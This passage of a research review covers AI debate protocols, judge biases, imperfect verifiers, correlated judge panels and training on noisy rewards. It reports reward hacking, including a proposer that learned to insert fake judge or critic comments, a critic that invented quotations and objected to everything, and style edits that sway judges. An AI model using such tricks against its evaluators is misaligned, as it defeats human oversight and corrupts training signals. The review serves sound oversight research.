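| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In the first three rows, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. The judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers. Their false positive rates fell by 7 to 10 points, while their false negative rates hardly changed. On code, the two weaker pairs showed no measurable gain.

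In the mathematics experiments, the measured benefit of debate depended on the baseline. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but was no better than showing the judge the answer alone. The proposer's one-sided defence had made the judge worse, and adding the critic only reversed that effect. With the weakest pair, the judge did better with the answer alone than with a debate.

### Checking the critic or copying it

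Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped on code and puzzles when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions failed for the two weaker pairs. In the samples of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% under consultancy but only 31% under debate. Because they tested only five pairs, they treat the two-condition rule as a well-supported hypothesis.

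These failures violate the theorems' assumptions that the critic can find a flaw if there is one and that the judge can settle the disputed point independently. The second assumption is doubtful even for a judge that gained from debate. Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because questions that fool the critic are harder, but the researchers conclude that the judge is probably rubber-stamping the critic's opinion much of the time. A judge that does this is only as reliable as the critic, so the protocol is not sound against a dishonest critic.

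The critic in this study had no reason to be dishonest, because it wasn't rewarded for winning and could agree with the proposer. A commenter on the June post objected that this was a grader with extra scaffolding rather than an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial. The results show that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but not that an honest debater beats a dishonest one.

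They also don't test the back-and-forth that the theorems rely on. In the May paper, removing every speech after the critic's opening made no measurable difference on the three pairs that benefited.

Debate helped less when the judge was stronger. On code, replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score stayed at about 0.84. Debate's lead fell from 14 points to 3, and with a simpler prompt it was only 2 points and no longer statistically significant. Debate therefore seems to help only when the judge is too weak to do well without a critic but can still check the critic's claims.

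### Judges that debate made worse

A stricter test is to assign one debater the false answer and see whether the judge can still find the true one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, and each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

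People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but consultancy didn't help them. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after a debate, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after a debate, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. The other five models showed no significant change. A judge that finds both sides equally convincing may lose the benefit of what it knew beforehand, which would explain Gemma's result.

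The comparison between people and models is less clear than the paper's title suggests, because the human judges had more room to improve. The researchers selected them so that about half started with a false view of the topic, while most of the models started above 80%.

Carro and colleagues also gave model judges a true or false belief about the topic in their instructions. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 4% to 20% with a false belief. Sonnet's shift towards its given belief resembles the human tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion, which violates the assumption that the judge decides the final question on its merits. But a model told to hold a belief may just be following instructions, so the effect may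 not carry over to beliefs acquired in training.

### Errors that favour a style

A judge's preference for a certain style is an error that debaters can exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured such preferences in people, using debates between language models about who committed the crime in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or take advantage of the stronger influence of information that comes first. The altered side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

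These changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) across 369 participants, who each judged one debate. If the honest side would otherwise win 55% of debates, a shift of that size towards the liar would reduce its win rate to about 46%. The study was too small to show which of the four styles worked.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The average rewrite would probably have had a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, so the selected rewrites may better show what a trained debater would do.

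The order of speeches can also sway model judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second. In a protocol where the critic always speaks last, this bias would help the critic whether or not its objection was sound.

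The same experiment gave some support to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Models won more often when they defended the position they had consistently chosen before the debate. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those against the writer's own position as better. The questions had no right answers, so the results compare sincere arguments with insincere ones, rather than true with false.

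Any advantage from arguing for the truth may shrink as debaters become more persuasive. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders were significantly more successful when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but language models were not. The experiment tested persuasion without an opponent, and adding one might have restored the advantage.

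### Training against a judge with and without an opponent

None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained against the judge they faced. Such training gives a model thousands of chances to discover what the judge wrongly accepts. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its reward by exploiting these errors instead of doing the task better.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the rewards. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

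In the baseline, the model proposed a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short criticism before the vote and received the remaining share as its reward. A third version rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer, to show what was achievable with a perfect verifier.

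| Training reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. It made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas with the judge alone it fell while rewards kept rising. The judge's verdicts also remained about as closely related to the truth as before when there was a critic. This matters most when nobody knows the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

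The baseline proposer learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Debate-trained proposers did not learn to do this, though they still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The same trick works on nearly any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, those rewarded for matching known answers did much worse on new problems than on the training ones. The gap in reward was much smaller for models rewarded by the judge, so learning to persuade this judge generalized more easily than learning mathematics.

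Some of debate's apparent stability may be due to slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training would delay hacking even if the critic did nothing, though it would not obviously explain why the judge's explanations stayed careful.

### A critic that learns to object to everything

The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded. Suppose the solution is right and the judge would give it all eight votes if the critic agreed. Conceding then earns the critic nothing, while an objection that wins one vote earns 0.125. With a perfect judge, the critic would earn nothing either way, so conceding has no advantage over a false objection, and any error by the judge makes objecting the better choice.

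Before the researchers limited the length of criticisms, the critic won almost every debate by writing long ones, because the judge favoured longer texts. They capped criticisms at 50, 100 or 150 words and concluded that without a limit like this, debate training would probably lead to hacking. The cap also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. A critic that wins almost every time is easy to spot without knowing the answers, but a milder imbalance would be harder to detect and correct.

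Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without a reply. The normal judge had gained nothing from a reply. This is some evidence for the theoretical claim that longer debates let a weaker judge settle harder questions, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

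A dishonest critic does not necessarily ruin the proposer's incentives. In one test with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. Yet the proposer learned to ignore this instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate. If invented objections take similar numbers of votes from right and wrong answers, right answers still get more votes. But an instruction to mislead is easy to unlearn, so the test is weak evidence about a model that has acquired a dishonest goal in training.

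Debate can also make reward hacking worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work with a different model, in which the proposer became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious criticisms. They suggest the problems were too easy for the model, so it had little to gain from getting better at mathematics.

### Whether training finds the honest strategy

The theorems don't show that training will find the optimal strategies. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the known answers and found that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The theorems assume that a debater who knows the truth can demonstrate it to the judge, but in this experiment that was harder to learn than recognizing the right solution.

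It is also unclear how much the critic has to learn. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone produced more convincing but less accurate answers. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Selecting the most effective criticisms made no detectable difference beyond that, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rebuttal from the proposer helped on programming and grid puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

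Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because selection can only pick from solutions the model already produces, whereas a model in training can develop new tricks that a fixed critic can't adapt to.

Prover–estimator debate has fared worse. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play it on questions about long passages, with stronger models checking the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The theorem assumes that the prover can't improve on the estimator's probabilities and that an argument's subclaims determine its conclusion, and these results violate both assumptions.

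Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, rather than to scale alone. Their data can't separate the two explanations. In the main runs, the prover updated only once every five rounds for at most 100 rounds, and its behaviour barely changed. This did not seriously test the estimator, so the experiment doesn't show whether a capable prover would learn to be honest or find a better way to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

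## Filtering answers with imperfect verifiers and panels of judges

Many systems use a verifier without debate. A model keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one, which then goes to the user. This works well if the verifier is a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof. But unit tests and model judges sometimes accept wrong answers, and extra attempts don't filter those out.

### A ceiling on accepted answers

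Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 are right and the verifier accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so 18 of the 22 accepted answers are right, or 82%. Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers but doesn't change this proportion. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers instead, 18 of the 26 accepted answers are right, or 69%.

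In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and f its false positive rate. The accuracy of accepted answers is

pt/(pt + (1 − p)f).

Halving t does as much harm as doubling f, so false negatives are harmless only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this accuracy is a ceiling that more computing cannot raise. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a right answer within N attempts as the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that a single attempt passes. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, the chance is 18% after one attempt, 75% after ten and 81% after twenty.

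Real error rates can be much higher than 5%. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. If a generator is right 20% of the time, only 38% of the answers accepted at those rates would be right.

Unlimited attempts also weaken the incentive to be good at the task. Suppose a buyer pays a provider for each question on which it gets an answer accepted, and the false positive rate is 5%. A provider that is right 20% of the time needs 4.5 attempts on average, and one that is always wrong needs 20. If attempts cost almost nothing, both get paid for every question. With a limit of five attempts per question, the better provider gets paid for 71% of questions and the one that is always wrong for 23%.

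### Hard questions make extra attempts worse

The ceiling stays at 82% only if every question is equally hard. Suppose the model is right 39% of the time on half the questions and 1% of the time on the other half, so its average is still 20%. With one attempt per question, 82% of accepted answers are right. But the easy questions soon get an accepted answer, and further attempts go to the hard ones, where only 15% of accepted answers are right. If the system retries until every question has an accepted answer, overall accuracy falls to 54%.

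Difficulty does vary this much in practice. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. They actually did so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the consequences of imperfect verification on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check which programs worked. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

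They also gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and subtracted nothing for the number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. At a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all. The best limit varied a good deal between models. Code Llama's error rate rose only gradually with more attempts, so it could usefully make many more attempts when the penalty was low.

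With a penalty of 4, an accepted answer is worth having only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. In the example with easy and hard questions, accepted answers are right 92% of the time on the easy half and 15% on the hard half. The best limit in that example is one attempt per question, because a second attempt loses more to penalties on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones.

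### Stronger generators and the same tests

Iyengar looked at the same programming problems and found that a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs passed the tests. Across 17 models, this share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes are probably subtler, so only unusual inputs reveal them.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding because the two papers divide by different totals. Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. A weak model that is right 10% of the time and gets 1.5% of its wrong programs accepted ends up with 88% of its accepted programs correct. A strong model that is right 90% of the time and gets 31% of its wrong programs accepted ends up with 97%, because it writes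 far fewer wrong programs.

A verifier's false positive rate on one generator can greatly underestimate its rate on another. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% from a strong one.

Setting a separate passing score for each generator is an easy way to fix part of the problem, but it requires a verifier that gives scores, which unit tests don't. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, using 19 reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. With a single passing score for both generators, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the passing score separately for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

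Resetting the threshold requires some labelled answers from the new generator. Iyengar's planning method uses these as a pilot sample to choose how many answers to draw, from which models, and how strictly to check them. On new tasks it came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. One fixed rule, always applying the verifier with a passing score of 0.5, lowered the success rate of a software agent with only one attempt at each problem from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected good work, and the agent had no other attempt to use instead.

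### Checking an answer while it is being written

Discarding whole answers is wasteful if most go wrong early. A *process verifier* scores unfinished answers, ideally by the probability that the model will complete them acceptably. A sampler can then choose each token with probability proportional to the model's probability for that token multiplied by the verifier's score for the text up to and including it. If the scores are exact, this produces the same mix of answers as generating whole answers and discarding the unacceptable ones, with far less waste.

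Small errors in a verifier's scores add up over a long answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random. Acceptable texts contain no *c*, and *a* and *b* should be equally common in them. Suppose the verifier's score is 10% too high whenever a text ends in *a*. The sampler then picks *a* 52.4% of the time. A text of 100 letters has about 52 *a*'s instead of 50, well within the normal variation of about 5. A text of 10,000 letters has about 5,238 instead of 5,000, while the normal variation is only 50, so almost every text of that length is one a correct sampler would almost never write.

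A verifier can also be useless for choosing each token even though its scores are never far off. If each score reflects everything except the latest token, all the candidates for the next token get the same score, and the sampler chooses among them as if it had no verifier. The score still contains information about whether the previous token was a mistake.

Rohatgi and colleagues use that information by letting the sampler either add a token or erase the last one at each step. The weight on adding a token is the same as before, and the weight on erasing is the verifier's score for the current text. If the verifier scores some text 10% too high, the sampler is more likely to add the token that leads to it, but also more likely to erase that token afterward. Over a long run, these two effects cancel exactly, so errors on unfinished texts affect how long the sampler takes but not how often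 it produces one finished answer relative to another.

This exact cancellation requires a correct check of the finished answer. If the check accepts some wrong answers, the algorithm reproduces the mix of right and wrong answers that pass, and the ceiling on accepted answers still applies. For verifiers that are accurate only on average, without an exact final check, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee: the probability of most good answers is not too far below its correct value, though the permitted shortfall grows with the length of the answer.

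Erasing is also slow. The bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the answer's length, so for 1,000 tokens it is on the order of a million steps rather than a thousand, and the sampler may have to restart many times before it stops at a finished answer. In experiments with trained verifiers, backtracking came closer to the correct mix of texts in the letter task, and its advantage grew with length. It also gave a more accurate spread of lengths when a 0.5-billion-parameter language model wrote test cases for Python functions. These improvements mostly required more computation.

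### How many votes a panel is worth

Taking the majority verdict of several judges can also lower the error rate. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if they always give the same verdict, the majority is wrong as often as a single judge, 10% of the time, so the money spent on the other two is wasted.

Most panels are somewhere in between. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for identical ones. The average of n votes then varies as much as the average of

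n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. This is the panel's number of *effective votes*. However many judges join, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

Gupta and Joshi mention Kohli's (2026) finding, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that nine leading models carry about two effective votes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

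The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. On two other collections of sentence problems, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

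This test may exaggerate the correlation, because Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. But a panel choosing the better of two chatbot responses also had only 2.0 effective votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges: six frontier models (three from Google's Gemini family, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) and five small open-weight models. The judges chose between paired responses from RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a tied vote counted as wrong.

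| Panel | Judges | Effective votes, RewardBench | Average judge, RewardBench | Majority, RewardBench | Majority, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 5 | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Gemini | 3 | 1.64 | 87% | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| All frontier | 6 | 1.88 | 89% | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Frontier and open-weight | 11 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% | 71.3% |

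The most accurate judges shared the most errors. On RewardBench, the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok had a correlation of 0.56. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as the Gemini models were with each other. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight model was only 0.07, so combining the two groups doubled the number of effective votes. This made the combined panel the best on PKU-SafeRLHF, but on RewardBench it did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok alone because the open-weight models were much less accurate.

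The number of effective votes is therefore a poor guide to how often the majority is right. Even with equally accurate judges, the pattern of errors matters as well as the correlation. For example, three judges might each err 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of each pair. If any mistake shared by two of them is shared by all three, the majority is wrong 4.5% of the time. If every shared mistake involves exactly two of them, the majority is wrong 13.5% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that when they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable.

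Shared errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 questions, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 response pairs from one category of RewardBench. In 28% of these samples, the difference was significant when the test treated every vote as independent, but not when it treated each pair as one observation.

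A panel of judges with shared errors is barely harder to fool than one judge. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems each fooled at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges from this group brought no benefit, since it raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The extra calls did help on the GPQA science questions, where the typical wrong answer did not fool most judges. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 points.

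### Giving some judges more weight

A simple majority vote gives poor judges the same weight as good ones. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and also tried a standard method for estimating each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had much more success with Weaver, the method they introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 reward models and model judges scored them. Weaver turned the scores into accept-or-reject votes, dropped the worst verifiers, weighted the rest and picked the answer most likely to be right. Averaged over four sets of questions, its choice was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the model's most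 common answer. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%.

The results probably differ because the judges did. Kohli's nine models all had error rates between 28% and 36%, so weighting them differently could change little. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers varied by up to 37.5 points, so distinguishing good verifiers from bad ones could help a lot.

Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, because it estimates how good the verifiers are from how often they agree. A verifier's gap is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose half the answers are right and three verifiers have gaps of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If their errors are independent, any two of them both accept an answer more often than chance would predict, and the excess is a quarter of the product of their gaps. The excess is 12 percentage points for the first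 and second verifiers, 8 for the first and third, and 6 for the second and third. These three excesses are enough to calculate the gaps without any labels. For example, the first verifier's gap is the square root of 4 × 0.12 × 0.08/0.06, which is 0.8.

Now suppose the second and third verifiers share some mistakes, which raises their excess agreement from 6 to 10 points. The same calculation gives gaps of 0.62, 0.77 and 0.52. The best verifier now appears worse than the second, and the two that share mistakes both appear better than they are. Peer prediction can also overrate verifiers that share mistakes.

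Weaver uses a larger version of this calculation and also assumes that errors are independent. Its strong results show that the method can work even when this assumption is false, but they may not hold for every set of questions. On 646 GPQA questions, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a model judge.

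### Correcting a pass rate

Every bound in this section requires error rates as inputs, and so does the simplest use of a judge, which is to estimate how often a system is right. Suppose a judge passes 70% of an agent's answers. On a labelled sample, it accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If θ is the true share of right answers, the pass rate should be 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

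θ = (pass rate − f)/(t − f) = (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.67.

So the agent is right about 67% of the time, if the error rates are correct. If the judge instead accepts 50% of this agent's wrong answers, the same pass rate implies that the agent is right (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 50% of the time.

Small labelled samples alone can cause errors of this kind. If the 30% was measured on 50 wrong answers, of which the judge accepted 15, the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%. The corrected estimate then ranges from 73% down to 57%, even if the rate for right answers is known exactly.

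Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this uncertainty by estimating the agent's accuracy and the judge's error rates together. They use a small set of answers with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts. They also use the labelled set to calculate a range within which each estimated error rate must stay. If the judge accepted 15 of 50 incorrect answers, the range for the false positive rate would be roughly 23% to 38%. These limits keep scarce data from pushing the estimate to implausible values, but they add bias when the true rate is outside the range.

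Average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with earlier methods, and up to about 30% lower when Shen and colleagues estimated separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more confident and less confident. The gains were largest when there were few labels. The method reduces the labelling needed, but both sets of answers have to come from the same model, so it doesn't make it safe to reuse one agent's error rates for another.

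### When the error rates come from other agents

Evaluators often do reuse them, for instance to rank several agents with one judge. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) analyse how this can go wrong in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They assume that the judge sees only a trajectory, the record of an agent's actions and outputs, and that its errors depend on features of the trajectory such as length, not on which agent produced it. Agents that produce different trajectories therefore face different error rates.

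In one analysis of three judges of web-browsing agents, the judges accepted 84–88% of successful trajectories among the shortest third, but only 18–48% of successful ones among the longest. Longer tasks may differ in other ways, so length itself may not be the cause.

A difference of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A produces long trajectories and succeeds on 60% of tasks, while agent B produces short ones and succeeds on 50%. The judge accepts 50% of A's successes, 90% of B's successes and 10% of either agent's failures, so it accepts 34% of A's work and 50% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both figures using B's error rates, A's estimated success rate is 30% and B's is 50%. Developers then have an incentive to shorten their agents' trajectories, even if the agents succeed on fewer tasks as a result.

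In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected each pass rate using error rates that were exactly right on average over the calibration data. One agent's estimate was still off by 24.5 percentage points, and the method never recovered the true ranking in 250 runs. Measuring error rates separately for each type of trajectory helps only with a lot of data. With 48 types and 4,800 labelled examples, the typical error was still 7.7 points.

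Their remedy is for people to check a random sample of each agent's own work. Suppose the judge passes 70% of an agent's trajectories, and people check 100 chosen at random. They find that the judge passed 25 failures and rejected 5 successes, so it overcounted successes by 20 in 100. The corrected success rate is 70 − 20 = 50%, give or take about 10 points. This correction doesn't require knowing the judge's error rates or how they vary. A worse judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When people checked 12% of trajectories in the simulation with 48 types, the typical error was about 2 points.

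Random checks are also hard to game if the evaluator draws the sample after the agents have finished, because a developer can't arrange for the judge's mistakes to fall outside it. The evaluator still has to avoid stopping as soon as the result looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of 3,000 trajectories each, checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every trajectory. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of audits, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals designed for continuous monitoring.

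### Testing whether style changes the score

An evaluator can also look directly for exploitable errors by making irrelevant changes to a text, as Xu and colleagues did with peer reviews. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this with 545 short written answers to questions about workplace and student dilemmas. Their scoring system used language models to look for features such as collaborative behaviour, then combined them into a score from 1 to 5.

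Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. In an earlier study of a scorer that didn't use a large language model, duplicating the answer had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Random spelling errors had little effect until they altered about a third of the characters, and answers to the wrong question scored far lower. Adding a stock sentence about approaching the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental manner did raise the average, to 3.28.

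That increase is small, but the sentence is easy to memorize, and Walsh and Ivan did not test several such phrases together. Like Xu and colleagues, they chose the changes in advance instead of searching for weaknesses.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some judgments have no answer key to measure error rates against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. To get reliable labels, the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only preferences they held with strong confidence. Even so, the estimated agreement among people on the final 92 pairs was 77%. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%.

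With 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about 10 points either way, so the model may be little better than a coin toss. The labels are also researchers' opinions of proposals, not results of finished research, so a model could in principle disagree with the researchers and be right. A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

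A verifier that accepts 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones is very hard to correct for. The correction divides by the difference between those rates, 0.2, so a 2-point error in the pass rate becomes a 10-point error in the estimate. Using a panel is also hard, because a majority vote would need about 40 independent judges with 60% accuracy to be right 90% of the time, and Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges.

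## Training a model on an imperfect verifier's rewards

When a verifier filters a model's answers, its errors only limit accuracy, because filtering doesn't change the model. If developers instead use the verifier's verdicts as rewards, the model learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts. This training method, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, is a standard way to teach language models mathematics and programming.

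The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The most common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the question's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the question's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

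If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Random errors and the learning signal

Suppose a share a of the answers to a question is right. Let n be the verifier's false negative rate and f its false positive rate, and suppose its errors are random. The average reward is then a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f, and a right answer's expected reward exceeds this by

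(1 − n) − [a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f] = (1 − a)J, where J = 1 − f − n.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability a, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. Let J be 1 minus the sum of the verifier's false negative and false positive rates. A correct answer's expected reward is then (1 − a)J above the average, and a wrong answer's is aJ below it. A perfect verifier has J = 1, so random errors multiply both differences by J. With a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%, J is 0.7, so the expected training signal keeps its direction but has 70% of its strength.

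Dividing by the standard deviation makes verifier errors shrink the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers more on hard questions. With these error rates and a large group of answers, the gap falls to 70% of its error-free size if half the answers are right, and to 45% if only one in twenty is.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

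−η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, accuracy only drifts at random, and if J is below 0, wrong answers take over. Errors that leave J positive affect the speed of learning but not where it ends. The equation also implies that training can't help with a question the model never gets right, because the rate is zero when p = 1.

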